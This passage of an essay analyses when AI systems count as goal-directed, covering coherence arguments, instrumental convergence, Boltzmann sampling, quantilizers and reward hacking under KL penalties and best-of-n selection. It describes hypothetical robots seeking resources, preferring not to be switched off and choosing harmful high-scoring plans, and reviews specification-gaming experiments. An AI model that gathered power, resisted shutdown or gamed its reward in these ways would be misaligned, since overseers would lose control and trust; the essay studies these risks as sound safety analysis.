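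The boundary between solving puzzles and planning isn't sharp. The controller that Assran and colleagues built for robot arms solves a kind of puzzle in which the unknowns are the arm's movements. It counts as a planner because the energy depends on what the movements would lead to, and because the arm then carries out the movements the controller finds. To tell whether a system is solving a puzzle or planning, we need to know what its variables stand for and how its solution is used.

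Many energy functions in machine learning are defined over variables inside the model. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), an interview about agency, Beck says that training any neural network by gradient descent minimises an energy over its weights. He distinguishes energy-based models by a second minimisation, over the network's internal states. His example is the variational autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. Its loss has one term for reconstruction errors and another for how far the codes depart from a bell-shaped distribution. A low value of the second term means that the codes' distribution has a convenient shape, and it would be odd to call that a goal.

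Active inference uses two energy functions. Variational free energy scores the agent's beliefs, and expected free energy scores what the agent would observe in the world if it followed a plan.

### A utility for any behaviour, and a falling quantity for anything that settles

We can't separate the designs simply by asking which have a utility function and which have only an energy function, because both are too easy to find.

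The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the point about utility in a form that covers every possible agent. Let π be a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might have had so far. For each complete history h, define

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

Whatever happens in the world, an agent that follows π produces a history with a utility of 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and no other policy can do better. So every policy is optimal for some utility function. Even a robot that only twitches, and won't resist being unplugged, maximises its u.

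Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't exclude a robot that only twitches, because they leave open what counts as an outcome. Suppose a warehouse robot spends its battery moving one crate from left to right and back again all day. If outcomes are arrangements of crates plus the charge left in the battery, and more charge is better, this behaviour maximises no utility function, since the robot ends the day with the same arrangement and less charge. If outcomes are whole histories, the same behaviour can maximise a utility function. The conditions therefore put little constraint on an agent's behaviour unless we also assume that the agent cares about how things turn out.

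Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste something it wants. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah about how much follows from them. She thinks they imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes and can notice its own waste. It's harder to see how the pressure could affect the twitching robot, which doesn't want anything it could waste.

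The corresponding function on the energy side is a Lyapunov function, a function V of a system's state that falls as the system moves and is lowest where it comes to rest. For a cup of coffee cooling in a room at 20 °C, V can be the squared difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's, which is 3,600 when the coffee is at 80 °C, 900 at 50 °C and 0 at 20 °C. The Hopfield energy is a Lyapunov function for a network whose units switch one at a time.

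Anything that settles has one. Suppose a system follows a fixed rule and always comes to rest after a finite number of steps. Define

V(x) = the number of steps left before the system comes to rest from state x

V falls by 1 at every step and is 0 at rest. Like Shah's utility, it simply restates the behaviour we started with. (Coffee gets ever closer to room temperature without quite reaching it, but mathematicians have proved that Lyapunov functions also exist for stable systems of this sort, under mild conditions.)

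We can infer from a Lyapunov function that a system settles, whereas we can infer nothing about a system from Shah's utility. A clock has no Lyapunov function over the positions of its hands, because the hands return to the same positions every twelve hours and a quantity that keeps falling can't return to an earlier value. For the same reason, a delivery robot that leaves the depot every morning and comes back every night has no Lyapunov function over its positions on the map, even though it has a goal. The coffee has a Lyapunov function but no goal.

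### An energy for a language model

A LessWrong discussion shows how the two constructions can mislead together. The post that started it, *Consequentialists*, tries to preserve utility as a mark of agency by counting only simple utility functions. One can always write a utility function for a rock, but it amounts to a list of everything the rock did. As a practical check, the post adds that a hundred-dollar bill is useful to nearly any agent, but if someone leaves one on a rock, the rock doesn't use it and anyone can take it away.

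A commenter replied that simplicity wasn't enough, and gave the example of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer computes numbers, called activations, from the activations of the layer before, and a forward pass is one run through all the layers. The commenter thought one could probably find a reasonably concise energy function, about as complex as the network's weights, whose minimisation corresponds to a forward pass. This function would describe weights and activations, but would reveal little about what the model's personas, the characters it plays in conversation, "want".

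It's easy to write such a function down. Let h₀ be the input, h₁ to h_L the activations of the L layers, and f₁ to f_L the calculations that the layers perform. Then define

E(h₁, …, h_L) = Σ ‖h_l − f_l(h_{l−1})‖²

Each term is zero only if a layer's activations are what the previous layer's activations lead to, so the forward pass is the one configuration with an energy of zero. If the first layer doubles its input, the second adds 3, and the input is 2, the energy is

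E = (h₁ − 4)² + (h₂ − h₁ − 3)²

and the minimum is at h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 7. The same recipe works for a spreadsheet. For a language model, the formula has the same form whether the personas are honest, deceitful or absent. Someone could in principle compute every reply from it, so it leaves nothing out, but they would have to run the model to learn how a persona behaves.

This formula is no shorter than the network, since it contains every layer. The commenter expected that objection and conjectured that one could probably create approximate energy functions more compressed than the system's full policy, but that we would still learn little from them about its long-term behaviour. Nobody in the discussion produced such a function, but the post's author accepted most of the point. The author agreed that a powerful AI might be accurately described both as a system that accumulates familiar resources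 and as one that minimises an energy over its network's activity, and that the same might be true of human brains. The author describes people in terms of money and prestige because those are the concepts we have, and would happily switch to an alien mathematics that predicted people's movements better.

If that is right, a short description isn't necessarily a description of goals. A short formula for a brain's electrical activity could predict every movement of someone's hand without referring to the cup the hand is reaching for. A description of goals has to be useful for prediction and have a domain that includes things like cups.

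### A rock, a thermostat and a planner

The idea that we should describe something as having goals only when doing so is useful comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of, from the intentional stance, in which we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. (He also described a design stance, in which we rely on what something was built to do.) We can take either stance towards anything, but one usually works better.

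Ronny Fernandez used this idea to answer Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He agrees that every system maximises some utility, but proposes to call a system goal-directed only if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. "Best" could mean taking the least work. Someone facing a chess program could work through its source code by hand, but it would be easier to ask what move they would make if they wanted to win. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program that predicts the twitching robot by repeatedly printing "twitch" is no less accurate, and much shorter, than one that models the world, works out what each possible twitch would cause, and picks whichever scores best on Shah's utility. Nobody can use that utility to predict the robot in advance, because they need to know what the robot will do before they can write the utility down.

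New situations are where the two kinds of description come apart most clearly.

| System | As a mechanism | As an agent | In a new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | It falls as Newton's laws prescribe | It wants to reach the ground | It lands on a ledge and stays there |
| Thermostat | It heats when the sensor reads below the setting | It wants the room to be warm | Someone holds a candle to the sensor, and the room goes cold |
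| Warehouse robot | It has a rule for every position, arrangement and obstacle | It wants the pesticide away from the food | Someone blocks a door, and it uses another |

For the rock, the goal description makes the wrong prediction about the ledge and doesn't explain why the rock falls along a parabola. The goal description fits the thermostat better. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and on an ordinary day both descriptions are short and correct. The candle shows that the thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor, not in the room as a whole. We could fix the goal description by saying that the thermostat wants a high sensor reading, but this adds nothing to the mechanical rule. For the robot, the mechanical description needs an enormous table, while the goal description takes one line and correctly predicts what happens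 at a door that nobody had blocked before.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. A "device" is a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" has a utility function and a model of its surroundings, and takes a best action except for a small chance of a mistake at each step. Neither description has to be exact, and the observer starts with even odds. If M_g is the probability that the whole collection of agents gives to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the probability that the collection of devices gives to it, Bayes' rule yields

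P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They applied this to a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent they considered has the goal of reaching one balloon. The devices react only to their last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules.

Suppose the triangle goes four cells right, four up and four right again, along the only shortest path to the red balloon, and could have gone straight on at both turns. An agent that wants the red balloon makes no mistakes in 12 moves. Averaged over all possible error rates, Orseau and colleagues' formula gives this a probability of 1/13, and the red balloon is one of four possible goals, so M_g is at least 1/4 × 1/13, or 0.019. A device has a harder time, because it sees an empty cell ahead at every step and has to turn at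 some of them and not at others. It went straight on 7 times and turned once when its last move was to the right, and went straight on 3 times and turned once when its last move was up. The formula for devices gives

M_d = (3! × 7! × 1!/11!) × (3! × 3! × 1!/7!) = 0.0000054

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore above 99.9%.

Now suppose the triangle circles a two-by-two-cell room, turning left at every wall, while all the balloons are outside a door that it keeps passing. After three laps it has been in each of four situations three times and has reacted to each one the same way every time, so M_d is (3! × 3!/6!)⁴, or about 0.000006. Only half its moves take it closer to the balloons, and M_g is about 0.00000001, so the probability that it is a device is 99.8%.

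In both cases the answer depends on which devices and which agents the observer considers. A device that received its position on the map as input would easily have followed the path to the red balloon, and an agent with the goal of walking in circles would have explained the laps. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that agency is relative to the observer in this way. In their most general version, the devices include every computer program, with shorter programs more probable. Some of those programs are interpreters that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter to the description. To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

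Their test also allows a system's goals to change. A system that switches from one balloon to another still counts as an agent as long as it doesn't switch often. This is relevant to LeCun's configurator, which changes the weights on an agent's drives. Those changes may prevent any simple utility function from fitting the agent's behaviour over its whole life, but an observer could still predict it best by asking what goal it is currently pursuing.

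All these tests look at behaviour, which doesn't always show how a system works. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, which maps a position straight to a move without looking ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Beck says that planning and reasoning about what would happen otherwise are what make something an agent, and that an outsider can't tell a planner from a very sophisticated rule without looking inside it. His practical answer is close to Fernandez's. If modelling the behaviour as a plain rule takes a huge number of parameters, and modelling it as a search through possible futures takes about 40, he will use the second model and call the system an agent. He also suggests measuring how much information a system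 takes in from its past and over how long, but concedes that this measures how sophisticated its behaviour is, not whether it has a reward function.

Shah raised a different problem in reply to Fernandez. Many people with no technical training predict their laptop best by imagining that it is trying to do something, but they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Another participant pointed out that a mouse is also best described as an agent, and suggested that a system's danger depends on how powerful an optimiser it is under its best description. A third doubted that the test would help engineers in advance. To find out whether a planned AI would count as a maximiser, they would have to work out how it would behave, and they could then check directly whether it would deceive anyone.

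### Why agents gather resources, whatever the score is called

Leventov conceded that his four designs would still show instrumental convergence, and so would tend to gather resources whatever their final goals. The usual argument for it needs three premises about the agent:

1. It has a score for possible futures of the world.
2. It predicts which futures its actions would lead to, and uses the score to choose among them.
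3. It selects strongly, so that a better plan nearly always beats a slightly worse one.

The argument also needs a fact about the world, that things like money, keys, electricity and computing power make more futures reachable. Let A be the set of futures the agent can bring about without some resource, and B the set it can bring about with it. If it can always leave the resource unused, B contains everything in A, and so

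min over B of E ≤ min over A of E

Under the utility −E, the best future in B is at least as good as the best future in A. An agent gains from getting a resource when the best future in B is better by more than the utility lost in getting it. This is true for a great many goals, though not all.

The warehouse robot is an example. Suppose it predicts an 80% chance of separating the pesticide from the food, because someone may have locked a door, and a 95% chance if it first takes the master key from the office. The average energies are

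without the key: 0.80 × (−3) + 0.20 × 1 = −2.2

with the key: 0.95 × (−3) + 0.05 × 1 = −2.8

The robot takes the key unless fetching it worsens its score by more than 0.6. A robot with utilities of 3 and −1 would compare 2.2 with 2.8 and make the same choice. None of the premises depends on what the score is called or whether low or high numbers are good.

Each premise does exclude something, however. The memory network fails the first because it has no score for futures. Its lowest energy is −3 with or without a master key, so keys are no use to it. The twitching robot fails the second, which Fernandez illustrates with a variation on the example. He imagines describing the exact consequences of the robot's twitches in immense detail and giving that description to a capable planner as its goal. The planner would want more computing power, a better model of its surroundings and some protection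 against being switched off. The actual robot achieves the same score without wanting any of these, because the score describes what it does and plays no part in causing it.

A conventional chess program satisfies all three premises within a very small world. It searches hard through possible futures, and it gathers resources, for example by nearly always capturing an undefended queen. But the futures it considers contain only chess positions, and its only actions are legal moves. It can't plan to obtain a faster computer, because no sequence of moves in its search leads to one. So it matters how much of the world the score and the predictions cover, just as much as whether they are about futures.

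Shah's argument doesn't imply that people won't build systems that satisfy the premises. He told Fernandez that he wanted people to base arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, and that their views were compatible. *Consequentialists* gives one evolutionary reason to expect such systems. An animal with one reflex that puts food into its mouth and another that spits out whatever is there will starve, so selection favours animals whose reflexes work together to gather what they need. Developers who grade an AI by its results are selecting in a similar way, and they may do so whether the training formula has a plus or a minus sign in front.

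On these premises, the argument applies to some of Leventov's examples better than others. LeCun's agent assigns a cost to predicted states of the world and searches for the plan that minimises it, so the argument applies to it about as well as to any utility maximiser. An active inference agent scores the observations its plans would bring. It also values information, which gives it one more reason to seek good sensors and access to more places. ReduNet sorts data into classes. Each layer takes a small step that spreads the classes further apart in the network's internal features, so its score measures numbers inside the network, and the network raises that score rather than lowering it. A GFlowNet has a reward for the objects it builds. If those objects are plans that a robot will carry out, and the reward depends on where they lead, only the premise of strong selection is in doubt, because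 the network produces each plan in proportion to its reward and will sometimes produce one that leaves the master key where it is.

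## Sampling: choosing in proportion instead of choosing the best

A system that draws its plans at random, with better odds for better plans, does not maximise its utility. This is the strongest case for a real difference between an energy-based agent and the textbook maximiser, because it concerns the decision rule, which a change of sign can't affect. If u(x) is the utility of plan x, the sampler takes x with probability

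p(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution for the energy −u at temperature T. A GFlowNet whose reward is exp(u/T) aims at the same probabilities.

The argument that agents gather resources assumes that they nearly always choose a better plan over a slightly worse one. The warehouse robot's average utility was 2.8 if it took the master key and 2.2 if it didn't. A maximiser always takes the key. A sampler that chooses between these two plans at T = 1 takes it with odds of e^0.6 to 1, or about 65% of the time. At T = 0.1 the odds are about 400 to 1.

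### One excellent plan and a million mediocre ones

Suppose a robot has one excellent plan with a utility of 10 and a million mediocre plans with a utility of 5 each. At T = 1, the excellent plan has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the mediocre plans have a combined weight of 1,000,000 × e⁵, or about 148 million. The sampler therefore picks a mediocre plan about 6,700 times as often as the excellent one, even though the excellent plan is about 148 times as likely as any particular mediocre plan.

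The combined weight of n plans with the same utility u is

n · exp(u/T) = exp((u + T log n)/T)

so the group competes like a single plan with a utility of u + T log n.

| Temperature | The million plans compete like one plan worth | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 6,700 to 1 for a mediocre plan |
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 45 to 1 for a mediocre plan |
| 0.3 | 9.1 | 17 to 1 for the excellent plan |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 72,000 to 1 for the excellent plan |

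The odds are even at a temperature of about 0.36. Multiplying all the utilities by 5 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2, so sampling and maximising differ in degree. How much they differ depends on the temperature, the scale of the scores and the number of alternatives. If we know only that a robot samples its plans, we can't tell whether it will usually take the best one.

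A robot that chooses among ten actions at each of a hundred steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences. If one of them had a utility of 10 and the rest had a utility of 5, the temperature would have to be below about 0.022 for the robot to choose the best one more than half the time.

The way designers count plans also affects a sampler's choices, but not a maximiser's. Suppose the program for the delivery robot, whose four routes have utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0, lists the third route as a thousand separate plans, each with a slightly different pause at the first corner. A maximiser still takes the first route, but at T = 1 the sampler's chance of taking the third rises from 0.5% to 83%. Economists who use the same formula to predict how people travel call this the red-bus, blue-bus problem. If a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, the formula predicts that painting half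 the buses blue will raise the bus's share from a half to two-thirds.

### A maximiser with a noisy score

We can reproduce the sampler's choices exactly with a maximiser that adds random noise to its scores. Imagine that each plan has an alarm that goes off at a random moment, and that plan x's alarm has an average rate of exp(u(x)/T) per hour. The chance that a particular alarm goes off before all the others is its rate divided by the total of the rates, which is p(x). If t is the time when plan x's alarm goes off, then

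−log t = u(x)/T + g

where g is random noise that is at most z with probability exp(−exp(−z)). Statisticians call this the Gumbel distribution. The earliest alarm has the highest value of −log t, so a robot that adds independent Gumbel noise to each u(x)/T and takes the highest total makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as the sampler.

The economist Daniel McFadden built a theory of travel choices on this equivalence in the 1970s. In random utility theory, every commuter maximises utility, and the noise stands for things the economist can't observe, such as a bad knee or a dislike of crowds. The probabilities describe the economist's ignorance rather than randomness in the commuter's choices.

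Whether a sampling robot counts as a maximiser in this sense depends on how long the noise lasts. A commuter with a bad knee today will still have it tomorrow, so a single utility function can fit both days. A robot that draws new noise for every decision might pay to exchange the first route for the second and pay to change back a minute later. No fixed utility function over routes fits that behaviour. The Gumbel equivalence therefore applies to each choice separately and does not give the robot stable preferences.

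If the robot draws the noise only once, for complete plans that cover the rest of its working life, sampling makes it less certain which plan will win, but the robot then carries out that plan without wavering. The plan may include what to do if someone blocks a door or reaches for the off switch.

The equivalence also works in the other direction, since a maximiser that makes Gumbel-distributed errors when it estimates utilities is a sampler. At T = 1, the largest of a million such errors averages about 14.4. The mediocre plan with the largest error will then seem to be worth about 19.4, and the excellent plan about 10.6. The robot takes the top score, so it chooses a mediocre plan because it overestimated that plan's utility.

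### Average utility plus entropy

The sampling distribution also maximises a score of its own. We have already seen that the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy. If we reverse the sign, it has the highest value of

J(p) = Σ p(x) u(x) + T · H(p)

which is average utility plus temperature times entropy. A perfect sampler is therefore a perfect maximiser of J.

This doesn't make it an expected utility maximiser in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the value of a fair coin toss between two options is exactly halfway between their values. J also includes entropy, which isn't linear. Suppose two routes each have a utility of 10 and T = 1. Always taking the same route gives J = 10, but tossing a coin to choose gives J = 10 + log 2 ≈ 10.69. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either route, and no utility function over routes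 can produce that preference, because an average of two numbers can't be higher than both.

J assigns a number to the agent's whole pattern of behaviour, not to an outcome. One could find such a score for any pattern, just as Shah found a utility for any policy. J is more informative because the utilities in it come from outside, and we can use it to limit how much the sampler gives up. The sampler's J is at least as high as that of always taking the best plan, which is u_max, and the entropy of a choice among n plans is at most log n. So

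average utility ≥ u_max − T log n

With a million and one plans at T = 1, this guarantees only that the average loss is at most 13.8, and the actual average loss is almost 5. At T = 0.2, the limit is 2.8 and the actual average loss is about 0.00007. Calling the system a maximiser at that temperature would not mislead anyone about the average utility it gets.

### Choosing one step at a time

Agents that act over many steps rarely list complete plans. They estimate how well things can go from each situation, using the Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that s′ comes next. For an ordinary maximiser with a fixed number of steps left,

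Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Q is the value of taking a particular action and V is the value of being in a situation. The soft Bellman equations keep the equation for Q and replace the maximum:

V(s) = T log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T)

The agent then takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T). Q still averages over possible outcomes using their true probabilities, so the agent doesn't assume it will be lucky. Tan and Hong trace policies of this form in reinforcement learning to work from 2017, and report that recent versions learn from less experience and can represent several distinct good actions at once.

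With n actions available, the soft V is at least the highest Q and exceeds it by at most T log n. As T goes to zero, this gap goes to zero and the soft equations become the ordinary ones. Over K steps, the soft and ordinary values differ by at most K · T log n.

Suppose a left turn takes the delivery robot to a junction where it can choose between routes worth 10 and 9, and a right turn leads only to a route worth 10.2. The ordinary equations value the left turn at 10 and the right turn at 10.2, so a maximiser turns right. At T = 1 the junction has the soft value of 10.31 that we calculated earlier, so the soft agent turns left slightly more often than right. At T = 0.1 it turns right about 88% of the time.

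The soft agent values the junction partly because it offers a choice. This matters for the claim that sampling makes an agent less likely to gather resources. If the master key opens ten plans worth 2.8 each, the sampler is as likely to choose one of them as it would be to choose a single plan worth 2.8 + T log 10, or 5.1 at T = 1. It then takes the key about 95% of the time, compared with 65% when the key opens only one plan.

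The same effect can make an agent with no goals avoid being switched off. Suppose every reward is zero, and a robot chooses between switching itself off for good and staying on for a hundred steps with ten possible actions at each. Staying on has a soft value of 100 · T log 10, and switching off has a value of 0. At any temperature, the odds are 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of staying on, because staying on leaves 10¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences. At T = 1, the robot would need a reward of 230 units for switching off to make the odds even.

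This result depends on bookkeeping. If the designers treat a switched-off robot as still choosing among ten actions that do nothing, the preference for staying on disappears. It also disappears if they penalise departures from a base policy π₀ instead of rewarding entropy. The soft value is then

V(s) = T log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/T)

which is zero in every situation if all the rewards are zero. The robot would switch itself off as often as the base policy does. A base distribution also solves the problem of the thousand pauses, since the designers can divide the third route's probability among them.

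### Quantilizers

The best-known proposal for making an agent safer by having it choose at random depends mainly on a base distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk), called such an agent a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Its utility function leaves out something its operators care about, and the plan with the highest score may do great damage to that.

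A q-quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution γ by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q. If γ describes what human workers would do, a 0.01-quantilizer acts like a worker on one of their best days out of a hundred. Drawing from the top fraction q multiplies a plan's probability by at most 1/q. For any hidden cost c(x) that is never negative, we therefore have

average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost of γ

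Suppose one human plan in 100,000 separates the pesticide from the food by locking a colleague in a storeroom. That plan gets the highest score, and it does 1,000 units of harm that the utility function does not include.

| Decision rule | Chance of the harmful plan | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
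| Maximiser | Certain | 1,000 |

According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on cost gets more expected utility.

A Boltzmann sampler has no such guarantee, even with the same base distribution. Suppose a plan with a base probability of one in a million is mistakenly assigned a utility of 30, and every other plan has a utility of 5. At T = 1, the sampler multiplies the bad plan's relative odds by e²⁵ and chooses it about 72,000 times for each time it chooses anything else. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Both systems choose at random, but the quantilizer is safer because it limits how far any plan's probability can rise above the base, while in the sampler a high enough utility can outweigh any base probability, however small.

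The guarantee weakens when a quantilizer makes many decisions. Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of twenty crossings, the base policy is a fair coin, and q = ½. The top half of two equally likely turns is the better turn, so the robot always takes it and follows a route that the coin would have chosen about once in a million trips. Quantilizing complete routes with q = ½ would only double that route's probability. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to step-by-step decisions by assuming, roughly, that hidden harm at each step is independent of harm at the others, and describes an efficient algorithm. That assumption is reasonable for harm such as scratched paintwork, but it fails if the harm comes from a combination of steps that are each harmless.

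*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Picking at random doesn't help if most of the apples at the top of the heap are rotten. If nine-tenths of the high-scoring plans begin by taking the master key, a quantilizer takes the key nine times in ten. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization in its analysis, so limiting optimisation in this way does not automatically remove the tendency to seek power.

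*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies which kinds of errors in the score the guarantee covers. A quantilizer has the best worst case if the score can overrate a plan by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If overrating is limited and underrating is not, either imitating the base or plain optimisation has a better worst case. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

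Carey also trained systems on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but its score measured how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which the ball could be kept trapped between two bumpers, a trick the designer didn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the faulty score in all three, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the recorded human play, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee.

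### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

A language model tuned on a reward with a KL penalty of strength λ is ideally a Boltzmann sampler whose base distribution is the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the model among replies for which the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely to do this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

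"Catastrophic Goodhart" treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. Its result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare among the original model's replies. Let F̄(t) be the probability that a reply's reward is above t. The reward has a heavy tail if F̄(t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at) · F̄(t) grows without limit for every a > 0. If the reward has a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some model has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The proof for trained models also assumes that generating a token only appends it to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished reply. Both assumptions hold for ordinary language models.

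To construct such a model, raise the total probability of all replies with rewards above t to c/t, leaving their relative odds alone. They are worth at least t each, so they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence this costs is roughly

(c/t) · log(1/F̄(t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t grows. For c = 10, we can compare a heavy tail of 1/t³ with a light tail of e^(−t):

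| t | Probability of a reward above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The model in the last row gives the same sort of reply as the original 99,999 times in 100,000. The remaining reply has a reward so high that it raises the average by more than 10. If true utility has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in its average value, so the model is about as useful as the original. With a tail of 1/t³, the partition function of the ideal distribution is infinite for every λ, so there is no best model at any penalty strength.

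Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the true utility are independent and both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises average true utility without limit. Independence matters because, without it, the highest scores can belong to overrated mediocre replies even with light tails. This can happen when errors occur only in mediocre replies, even if they average zero at every level of quality.

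They also considered an agent that picks at random from the actions whose reward is above some threshold. Raising the threshold amounts to quantilizing with a smaller q. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. So a quantilizer can end up selecting only for error, although in this case it does no worse than the base distribution.

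These theorems show that bad models with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that gave the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35. They conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely with reward models like these, but also that the KL penalty can't fully explain the success of reward-based tuning, because real errors are probably not independent of quality.

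A reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophe but can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Another remedy is to change the penalty. Dai and Du explain that the exponential reweighting comes from the KL divergence, and that other measures of distance give other forms. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare replies more heavily. It proves that the average reward then stays bounded for a fixed divergence, provided the tails meet a condition that some heavy tails satisfy.

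### Experiments with softer choice

KL penalties usually help in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a model trained on an ordinary reward did much better with the penalty than without it. When the researchers retrained the reward model to score unfamiliar replies cautiously, the penalty became unnecessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the penalty worked "decently well", and that also replacing the reference model periodically was sometimes better. Both results suggest that much of the penalty's benefit comes from compensating for a reward that is wrong on unfamiliar replies, and that correcting the reward can have the same effect.

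Developers can also select among the model's outputs without changing the model. In best-of-n, they draw n outputs, score them, and use the one with the highest score. In soft best-of-n, they instead draw one of the n with probability proportional to exp(score/T). Both methods raise the probability of any particular output by a factor of at most n, because the output has to be among the n draws. The quantilizer's limit on hidden harm therefore applies to both, with n in place of 1/q, even though best-of-n always takes the top score.

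In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that as n grows, the average true quality changes direction at most once. It may rise and then fall, which they call reward hacking, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Their method for finding the turning point needs examples with both the score and the true quality, so developers must be able to measure what they want in at least some cases.

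*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests soft selection on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to complete 60 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, without breaking safety rules about obstacles and human hands. A control model proposed 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a second simulator, the verifier, predicted and scored their results. The researchers deliberately introduced three kinds of error into the verifier's predictions. In the table, a success is a completed task with no safety violation, and the softer choice uses a different temperature in each row.

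| Error in the verifier | Top score: successes, violations | Softer choice: successes, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

Without selection, the arm succeeded in 43.8% of episodes and had violations in 10.3%. In every row, softer choice did better than taking the top score, but the best temperature varied between rows, and a very high one lost most of the benefit of selecting. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes. If these are independent, the standard error of a difference in success rates is nearly three percentage points, so chance could account for a good part of the improvement.

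Khattar and colleagues also examined why more candidates can be worse. Using saved decisions with noisy object positions, they discarded every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest. This rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The verifier had predicted all of these movements to be safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them. Softer choice makes the arm less likely to take the most overrated movement, but it helps little if the next few are overrated for the same reason.

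*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt about limiting optimisation as a general safety measure, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the score is right, and would probably reduce performance too much for the safety gained. Designers who sample would then be under pressure to lower the temperature, and at a low enough temperature the sampler becomes a maximiser again.

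## Amortisation: learning to answer in advance instead of searching

A delivery robot can search for the best route on every trip, or it can get the route from a network trained beforehand. Researchers call the second method amortisation, because the large amount of computation done in training is spread over many quick answers later. If each search takes 10 seconds, building a training set from 3,600 searches takes ten hours. A network that answers in a hundredth of a second saves that much time over about the next 3,600 trips.

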